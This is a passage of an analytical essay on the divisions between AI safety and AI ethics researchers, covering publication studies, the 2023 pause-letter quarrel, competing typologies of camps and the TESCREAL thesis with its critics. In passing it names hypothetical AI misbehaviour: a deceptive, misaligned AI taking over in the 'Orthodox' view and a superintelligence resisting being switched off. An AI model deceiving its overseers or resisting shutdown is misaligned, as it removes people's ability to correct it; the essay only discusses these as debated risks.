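Conference papers also leave out much of the argument. Of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, 761 were mainly about interpretability, but only 37 were about agent foundations, 21 about policy and governance, and 19 about safety when many systems interact. Just 28 in total were mainly about controlling untrusted AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks behind the field's public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed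 work.

That is slightly overstated. They gave each paper one main subject, based on its title and abstract, and many people study interpretability because they hope to catch a deceptive AI. Still, a network of conference papers would contain little of the essays about concentrated power or of MIRI's case, which appears mainly in a book and on websites.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) used a different technique, mapping which words occur together in the titles and abstracts of peer-reviewed safety papers. The words formed four clusters. The largest was about people and society, including trust and accountability. The others covered cybersecurity, methods such as neural networks and random forests, and the safe control of agents in uncertain environments. The paper cites these clusters as a reason to see AI safety as an extension of ordinary engineering safety.

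None of the clusters matches a current, but that is weak evidence that the currents do not exist. Conferences and journals favour problems that someone can solve in one paper, so a researcher who argues on LessWrong that AI will kill everyone may publish papers on making robots more reliable.

### Where the two literatures meet

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguished accumulative from decisive AI risks, has also studied the divide between safety and ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller, they included preprints from safety laboratories and individual researchers.

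AI safety and AI ethics researchers work on many of the same problems. Both groups want to understand how models reach their outputs, but safety researchers concentrate on a model's internal workings, while ethics researchers more often ask whether an explanation helps the person affected by a decision. Both doubt that existing tests measure what they are meant to measure. Both also worry about weak governance, which ethics researchers tend to approach through accountability and safety researchers through technical reliability.

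Other subjects appear almost entirely on one side. The ethics papers cover facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision, while the safety papers cover AI systems that redesign themselves and attackers who tamper with a system's reward signals.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field's arguments and how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. They use the scores to distinguish four ways of handling the dispute. By far the most common is disengagement, which does little of either and accounts for 95.4% of the papers. The remaining 163 divide as follows:

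| Way of handling the dispute | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Rejects the other field's framing | 26 | 6 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Combines concerns from both fields but avoids their disagreements | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the disagreements and tries to produce something useful to both | 21 | 38 |

They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but their scores cannot show that anyone refused. A paper on fairer mortgage decisions has no particular reason to mention superintelligence, so the 95.4% reflects specialisation more than hostility.

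The classification of the rare papers is also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is not an independent check.

The two fields overlap most directly on what values an AI should have. About a quarter of the bridging papers and more than a third of the confrontational ones discuss learning a reward from human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. A bridging paper might use this technique to study whose values a chatbot should follow. A confrontational paper might argue that no one can combine the values of people who deeply disagree into a single target.

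Some of the ideas the groups share belong to the structural current. Around one in seven papers in each of the three rarer groups discusses whether competition discourages safety precautions, and these papers largely agree that it does. But only six papers consider whether many individually safe systems could be dangerous together, the problem that Critch and Krueger raised in 2020.

Safety measures can also cause the harms that ethics researchers study. Silva and Oduro cite several papers that found that filters for toxic language and similar interventions harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers described this as a problem of ethics, but a developer who wants a safe chatbot would also need to know about it.

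### The quarrel over the pause letter

The best-known clash between the fields followed the pause letter of March 2023. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report that critics working on AI's effects on society thought the letter focused too much on speculative risks and disregarded the harm the industry was already causing.

The letter also raised more immediate concerns, and many of the early signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed cared more about those than about extinction. The criticism therefore applies better to the letter's most dramatic passages than to everyone who signed it, though those passages are what most people remember.

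Bristow and colleagues also collect broader complaints from the ethics side. Many ethics researchers regard claims about AI's abilities as hype and object when people put probabilities on disaster without evidence. They argue that safety researchers, who are mostly well-educated white men from fairly wealthy backgrounds, overlook dangers that fall mainly on other people.

Critics in AI ethics also suspect that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which helps attract investors and staff, and it may encourage rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Regulators thinking about rogue machines may also have less time for copyright or underpaid workers.

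Safety researchers reply that their critics rarely give good reasons for thinking uncontrollable AI is impossible or far away, and often use words such as "fearmongering" instead. If the danger is real, they say, working only on present harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. That comparison will not persuade anyone who doubts the danger. The safety side has a stronger case on motives, because a warning can benefit a company and still be true. According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers would be satisfied if safety researchers acknowledged that their warnings can help companies, whether or not the danger is real.

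#### Whether safety takes attention from ethics

The charge that AI safety distracts from AI ethics is easier to test. Suppose journalists write 100 articles a month about AI risks, 20 on safety and 80 on ethics. If the total is fixed and safety articles rise to 40, ethics articles must fall to 60. But if alarm about safety raises the total to 130, ethics articles can rise to 90 even with 40 on safety.

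In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström describes two early attempts to find out whether attention to AI safety takes support away from AI ethics or adds to it. Erich Grunewald examined measures of attention and resources after publicity for AI safety surged in spring 2023. AI ethics appeared to gain substantially during the rest of the year, although ChatGPT's popularity could have increased interest in both subjects. Daniel Friedrich ran an experiment in which people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethics problems. Häggström considers neither study conclusive.

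Silva and Oduro found that safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282 between 2020 and 2025, while ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at 5–7% of all papers. But at the general machine-learning and language conferences, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

Nobody knows how much AI ethics research would have grown without the growth in safety research. Papers are also a poor guide to what governments pay attention to. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy from its 2026 edition, which ethics researchers can reasonably call displacement even if their field as a whole is growing.

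### More than two camps

Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel has encouraged people to imagine two opposing teams. In the caricature, one team worries about current social harms, blames social structures and dismisses recent progress in AI. The other worries about extinction, treats it as a technical problem and believes the hype.

The usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", make the divide worse. Discrimination will not end soon, so "near-term" is a poor name for it, and someone who expects superintelligence within ten years is not thinking about the long term. Yet both sides want regulation, blame competition for some of the danger, and do not trust companies to govern themselves.

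People disagree about many other questions, such as whether intelligence is measurable, whether powerful models should be open to everyone and how far anyone can steer technology. Their answers may correlate with which side they are on, but plenty of people combine answers from both sides. Bristow and colleagues warn against ideological sorting, in which opinions that could vary separately collect into two opposing packages. This is close to what Converse called constraint. Bristow and colleagues rely on examples and published maps of opinion rather than a survey, so they show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

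They acknowledge that the differences are real. One of the deepest is how likely people think uncontrollable AI is, and many disputes about urgency and money follow from that. They also associate the safety side with utilitarian values and the ethics side with special concern for the worst off. This may describe tendencies, but a person who gives priority to the worst off also has strong reason to oppose an AI that would kill them.

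Häggström instead concluded that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics researchers, though he had expected to find them on both sides. He admits that his sympathies lie with AI safety. In the table above, ethics papers confront the other field about four times as often as safety papers do, which fits his impression. But a side that already has money and influential friends has less need to ask anyone else to step back. Bristow and colleagues also record safety advocates dismissing ethics concerns as "pet issues".

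Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that being replaced by digital intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and added that those were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Häggström objects that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who accuse the safety movement of sharing an ideology, left out the last part when they quoted him. Silva and Oduro also leave it out, and without it Hinton seems to dismiss a problem that he called urgent.

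Häggström is less convincing when he turns to psychology. He finds ethics researchers' arguments against worrying about existential risk so weak that he looks for other reasons for their view. One he suggests is that people used to analysing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill everyone. He calls this speculation, and ethics researchers could just as easily speculate about the reasons for his view. He also thinks safety advocates have added to the confusion by appealing to the interests of people who might live millions of years from now, when they could have talked about people alive today.

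Häggström would like safety and ethics researchers to unite against accelerationists, who think the greater danger is that regulation will slow AI down. Both fields want companies to be more careful, so an alliance on that question makes sense. But in a public debate in June 2023 about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark faced Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, and LeCun, whom he counts as an accelerationist. Mitchell and LeCun could share a side because the debate was about whether the danger was real, not how much freedom AI companies should have.

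## Typologies, and the claim that the currents are one ideology

Anyone who makes a typology of people chooses some questions on which they differ, groups those with similar answers and names each group. Häggström was doing this when he classed Mitchell as an AI ethicist and LeCun as an accelerationist, and remarked that the two had argued on the same side in 2023.

Each step can go wrong. Guides to the AI debate often mix moral outlook, occupation and preferred policy, so one person can fit several categories, just as a cheap Italian restaurant would fit two in a guide that divided restaurants into cheap, Italian and open late. People also change their minds or belong to several groups. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, one of the earlier guides, acknowledges that the factions are fluid and that insiders sometimes disagree about basic definitions. Opponents may also choose the names. Few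 people would call themselves "doomers", but journalists use the word as if it named an organized group.

People who write typologies of these schools usually have a place in them too. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen discloses that Coefficient Giving, which has a major role in his account, funds the journalism centre where he works.

### Orthodox and reform

In November 2022 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson was partway through a year at OpenAI. Critics were calling AI alignment a religion. Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, joked that if so, it was now big enough to have a Reform branch, which he belonged to, as well as the Orthodox branch of Yudkowsky and MIRI. He listed eight differences:

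| Question | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What decides humanity's fate? | A few elite engineers | AI, together with wars, politics and much else |
| Is public outreach worthwhile? | Only to a limited extent | It is close to a moral duty |
| What is the main danger? | A deceptive, misaligned AI | People using AI as a weapon, at least as much |
| Does research on existing systems help? | Not much | It is one of the only ways to test ideas |
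| How would disaster arrive? | Within hours or days | Slowly and visibly, while nobody manages to stop it |
| Should someone take drastic action to prevent a misaligned AI? | Perhaps | It might cause the disaster |
| What about mainstream science? | It is too slow | It has to join the effort |
| How far can pure intelligence get? | Far enough to take over the world | Not far without power supplies, machines and probably human allies |

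Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in the comments. He thought the first four rows were lopsided but basically right, and he took the Orthodox side in them. He called the last four unfair, writing that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of a takeoff lasting six months and that Orthodox people would love mainstream science to help.

In the disagreement over misuse, Kokotajlo guessed that people would be able to destroy the world with AI about a year before an AI could do it on its own initiative, and that there was a 5% chance they would do so in that year. He found this terrifying but thought the risk from misaligned AI was much higher. Someone who shared all his other assumptions but expected the gap to last twenty years could worry more about misuse.

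Another commenter objected that the eight questions split the real clusters of people instead of separating them from each other, since many people who don't expect doom are also wary of public advocacy. A third answered the questions and was Reform on five, Orthodox on two and neither on one.

That third comment suggests a way to test whether the two branches are ideologies in Converse's sense. If the answers depended on one another completely, each person would take all eight from one column. If people answered each question by tossing a coin, fewer than 1% would do that, and about 27% would take four from each column. One commenter's answers can't settle the question, but a few hundred completed lists would show which pattern people's answers are closer to.

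The scheme is also out of date. MIRI has since made persuading governments and the public its priority, so on outreach the original Orthodox institution now takes the Reform position. Aaronson has also changed the definition of Reform. In slides for a May 2023 talk, Aaronson (2023) listed it alongside AI ethics, which is concerned with dystopia, and AI alignment, which is concerned with extinction. He advised starting wherever one could make progress, whatever the worry, and he thought progress in science needed either data or a clear mathematical theory. This made Reform a method, so a researcher could share Yudkowsky's fears exactly and still be Reform.

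### Five people in three schemes

Journalists produced several new maps of the debate in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on slowing down. The news agency AFP's version, which The Standard in Hong Kong carried, has two warring camps, doomers and accelerationists, with a cautious middle between them. NPR's guide, which Texas Public Radio republished, has more groups, including effective accelerationists and the "tech right", the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists, AI ethicists and people who regard AI as a normal technology.

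The table shows where five well-known people belong in these two schemes and in Aaronson's. An asterisk means that the scheme's author did not place the person, so the placement is inferred from the author's descriptions of the groups.

| | Aaronson, 2022 | AFP, 2026 | NPR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Orthodox | Doomer | Effective altruist |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Orthodox, judging by his reply | Doomer* | Safetyist |
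| Dario Amodei | Reform* | Doomer | Aligned with effective altruism |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reform* | Doomer | Safetyist |
| Yoshua Bengio | Reform* | Doomer | Safetyist* |

Of the ten possible pairs among these five people, only Hinton and Bengio are grouped together in all three columns. Even counting that match gives Aaronson's scheme slightly too much credit, because both men say they became alarmed in 2023, after he wrote it. They count as Reform because they work through mainstream science and public warnings, but their fear of losing control to AI is closer to the Orthodox answer.

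AFP sorts mainly by attitude to AI's dangers, so it groups Amodei with Yudkowsky. This is reasonable in that both think AI could be catastrophic, but Amodei builds frontier AI and Yudkowsky wants it stopped, so you can't tell from the label "doomer" which remedy someone favors. AFP's middle camp consists of companies, while the other two consist mostly of individuals. AFP describes OpenAI as talking about the dangers of AI while accelerating, which is close to what critics say when they call Amodei a hypocrite. If AFP had classified Anthropic as a company, it might well have put Anthropic in the middle camp. NPR lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the significant figures of the tech right.

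NPR's main distinction is that effective altruists generally fund AI safety work, while safetyists do the research and campaign for regulation. By that rule Yudkowsky, a researcher and campaigner who is not known for funding anyone, should be a safetyist. Amodei fits neither description well. The rule also mixes a moral outlook with an occupation, so an effective altruist who takes a job in AI safety research belongs in both groups. NPR is right that Yudkowsky's fiction helped spread ideas that effective altruists like, but in 2012 a leading effective altruist recommended against funding his institute. NPR's statement that MIRI focuses on mathematical approaches to safety is also out of date.

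The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts people by what they want done. Among executives, it puts Amodei under "Slow down", Sam Altman and Elon Musk under "Shifted", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft under "In the middle". But "Shifted" describes a person's history, not a position. The headings also separate five executives who were saying fairly similar things that month. By the newspaper's own account, Altman, Musk and Hassabis had all just expressed support for Amodei's call to slow down, while Nadella had backed "deliberate pacing".

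A newcomer who assumed that everyone worried about catastrophic AI risk agreed would still learn something from any of these guides. But readers go wrong when they infer a person's other opinions from the heading that person is listed under.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's Ethical AI team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think the divisions between doomers and accelerationists conceal a shared ideology. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), Gebru had already blamed effective altruism for a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. She and Torres extended the argument in a 2024 *First Monday* paper to seven movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL.

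In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public discussion from 2023, the two explain how they came up with the acronym. They kept having to list the movements that each influential person belonged to, and the lists made their paper unreadable. Torres describes the seven roughly as follows:

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
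| Extropianism | The first organised form of transhumanism, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon far surpass people |
| Cosmism | Humanity's descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should learn to think as rationally as possible |
| Effective altruism | People should do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | The value of present actions depends almost entirely on the far future |

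According to Torres, transhumanism is the backbone of the bundle, and longtermism joins the other ideas into a single view of what the future should be like.

#### Eugenics and utopia

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces the paper's central claim that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics.

Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists wanted people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and others to have fewer, which would change the population over many generations. From the 1970s, enthusiasts saw genetic engineering as a quicker method, and later ones added nanotechnology and AI. Torres argues that transhumanism connects the two waves. Some of the first eugenicists imagined replacing humanity with something superior rather than just improving it,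 and in the late 1980s and early 1990s modern transhumanists combined this ambition with the new methods. Globaia, which provides a digest of the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society.

The other common root is the utopian hope that AGI, if it goes well, could let people live forever, settle other planets and create enormous numbers of digital minds. Torres cites an estimate of 10⁵⁸ possible future people, compared with 1.3 billion now living in multidimensional poverty, so on longtermist reasoning AGI matters more than poverty. In Torres's account, doomers and accelerationists share this hope and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone.

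Gebru thinks the ideology suits billionaires because they can follow it by trying to save humanity, without giving up their wealth or treating their workers better. Both critics call it a secular religion.

The paper also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the currents' intellectual origins. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can test a system built for a specific use but cannot properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. MIRI also thinks testing is inadequate, though for a different reason.

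#### Texts, people and money

Gebru and Torres draw on the movements' own writings. Torres says that Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined it in transhumanist terms. Gebru was surprised to find that Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote an early book on AGI and a Cosmist manifesto, hoped AGI would lead to beings that were no longer human. Torres also collected discriminatory remarks by people in the movements, and notes that several leading longtermists had cited Charles Murray approvingly, whom Torres calls a noted racist. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, also mentions the movements' emphasis on IQ.

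Bostrom is their best example of how the movements share members. Torres describes him as a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the Singularity, worked closely with Goertzel, has ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru adds that members of the movements attend the same conferences.

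Along with their evidence about money, they explain the AI race. Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind. When Google bought it, Musk and others started OpenAI because they feared what Google would do. Some OpenAI staff then thought the company was too careless and founded Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud. Gebru says that each time, people in the bundle panicked about AGI in the wrong hands and built another company to save humanity from it.

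This is the most convincing part of the thesis. It explains how fear of AI could speed up its development, and AFP's guide, an independent source, also reports that OpenAI's backers were partly motivated by distrust of Google. But the mechanism requires only fear and ambition, so it would work just as well without eugenics. People who had never heard of transhumanism might also rush to build a dangerous weapon if they thought a rival would build it first.

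According to Globaia's digest, the paper includes the caveat that not everyone associated with the movements believes everything in the bundle, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideas. The paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI, so a survey of ordinary engineers wouldn't refute it.

### Replies and answers

One reply is that an idea's origins don't show whether it is true or what people now believe. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped invent correlation, which Field used to look for worldviews among AI researchers. Using correlation doesn't make Field a eugenicist. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* makes a related complaint, that the acronym lets critics attribute the worst opinions of anyone in the seven movements to all of them.

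Gebru and Torres answer that the attitudes survived. Once Torres started looking for racism and contempt for disabled people in the community, examples "sort of pop up everywhere". That would answer the objection about present belief if the examples were typical, but a list of shocking remarks can't show how common such remarks are. Showing that would require comparing the movements with a similar group, such as philosophers or software engineers in general. The AE Studio survey offers a small piece of evidence against the stereotype about intelligence, because alignment researchers greatly overestimated how much their colleagues valued it. Even if the charge of bigotry were entirely fair, it would have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off.

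#### Whether opponents can share an ideology

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the ideas as if they held them all. Brennan writes that effective altruists commonly worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Gebru and Torres include in the bundle both Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

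Brennan concedes that the two share the assumptions that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's intellectual descendants should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant who listened to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice that both believe in elections. Brennan thinks the acronym can help outsiders confused by Silicon Valley by pointing to assumptions that insiders don't bother to state.

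Torres had already answered the objection in much the same terms. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that doomers, accelerationists and the moderates in between are debating within one shared worldview. Torres also mentions that Andreessen had put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, which might be a sign of shared identity but might equally be a joke at his critics' expense. By contrast, people do call themselves rationalists or effective altruists in earnest.

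An ideology includes prescriptions as well as a shared background, and here the shared worldview doesn't predict the prescriptions. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share the vision but want opposite policies. Torres, one of the bundle's fiercest critics, rejects the vision but, as Brennan points out, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres therefore agrees with Yudkowsky more than Andreessen does on the most urgent question.

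Gebru and Torres could reply that the agreement is temporary. Yudkowsky seems to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once people know how, while Torres might want it never built. A survey could test this by asking worried people whether humanity should ever build superintelligence, and whether they hope for radical human enhancement, digital minds and the settlement of space. If the answers were closely correlated, the bundle would have some of the constraint that Converse described, at least in its long-term aims. The existing surveys didn't include these questions.

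#### People outside the seven movements

Many people are alarmed about AI without belonging to any of the seven movements, and Gebru agrees that Hinton and Bengio did not belong to them. She says the two became alarmed because companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI brought deep-learning researchers together with people who held the TESCREAL vision. Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's, co-founded OpenAI. Bengio talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and, by Gebru's account, was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode".

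Contact of this kind can explain where someone heard an argument, but it can't show that they accepted it for bad reasons. Hinton and Bengio say the capabilities of new language models persuaded them. Gebru's explanation also makes the theory hard to test. If outsiders count as members once the argument persuades them, no worried person can be a counterexample. To avoid this, Gebru and Torres would have to say what else Hinton would now believe if he had joined, such as that people ought to become digital.

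Their better answer is that the paper is about the race to build AGI, not about everyone who fears AGI. On that reading, Pope Leo and Steve Bannon are not counterexamples to the thesis, but the thesis also doesn't support the claim that concern about catastrophic AI risk is a single ideology.

#### The danger of utopian reasoning

Torres left longtermism partly after reading about utopian movements that turned violent. If the goal is paradise and the ends justify the means, it is hard to rule out any means. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* argues that the danger is no longer hypothetical, since the movement has tens of billions of dollars behind it and some of its members call for policies that could raise the risk of nuclear war. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky, for example, for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that develop forbidden AI, even nuclear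 powers.

Brennan answers that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that a moratorium of the kind Torres wants would also need some threat of force behind it. Effective altruists discuss repugnant thought experiments, as moral philosophers generally do, but they look for reasons to reject the conclusions. They mostly do ordinary things like raising money and advising governments, and they condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud.

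That fairly describes most of their behaviour so far. Torres worries about what a few people might do if they became convinced the whole future was at stake, and the good conduct of the majority doesn't rule that out. But the same worry applies to anyone who believes a catastrophe is close, including people who want to save only those now living.

Brennan is less clear about what the quarrel is about. She first says that Torres and longtermists disagree about facts, such as whether AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years, but later says that they disagree entirely about what utopia should look like. The factual question matters more for policy. Someone who strongly preferred Torres's ideal society would still need to know whether AI was likely to kill everyone before people could build that society.

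### "Effective altruist" as a political label

The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" during a month of criticism from the Trump administration that began with Coxon's resignation. In the same post, the department promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". The slogan is an odd answer to Coxon, since a person can be both an American patriot and an effective altruist. Calling Coxon's warning a product of effective altruism makes it sound foreign and lets officials avoid discussing whether it is true.

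Some of the connections are real. NPR reports that people consider Amodei aligned with the movement. It also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's largest AI safety funder, now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another of the company's founders. These ties may help explain which ideas Anthropic's leaders take seriously, but they can't explain why Sanders, Bannon and Musk also wanted to slow AI down.

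The label also means different things to different critics. Gebru and Torres see effective altruists and accelerationists as two wings of one movement, while the accelerationists see effective altruists as the enemy. AFP reports that Andreessen's allies call their opponents a well-financed doomsday "cult" and also accuse them of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. These accusations fit together badly, because a front doesn't need to believe what it preaches, as members of a cult do.

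### Whether all doomers want control

Dossier avoids that problem by dividing the doomers in two. One camp consists of effective altruists around San Francisco, who want to halt AI or, if they can't, leave it to a few approved friends. The other is corporate, with Amodei as its main representative, and claims that careful companies like his can manage the danger. Dossier grants that most doomers are sincere but says both camps agree that the right people, meaning themselves, should be in charge.

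The charge is strongest against the corporate camp, and a company's sincerity doesn't answer it. If a safety law cost every AI developer $10 million a year, it could put a start-up out of business but would barely affect Anthropic, whatever Amodei's reasons for supporting it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, objects to safety rules on these grounds.

The charge that people who warn about AI want to control it fits MIRI much less well, since Anthropic would have to obey MIRI's draft treaty too. Whoever enforced the treaty might become dangerously powerful, but that isn't evidence that MIRI's staff hope to enforce it themselves. The charge fits worst with people such as Vitalik Buterin, who fears AI catastrophe but distrusts central authority.

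Accelerationists also seek influence. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and Brockman founded a political fund, Leading the Future, to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who want to regulate it. Anthropic is leading an effort to match the spending of Andreessen and his allies. If this counts as trying to control AI, both sides are doing it. Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* had already made that accusation against every camp in the debate.
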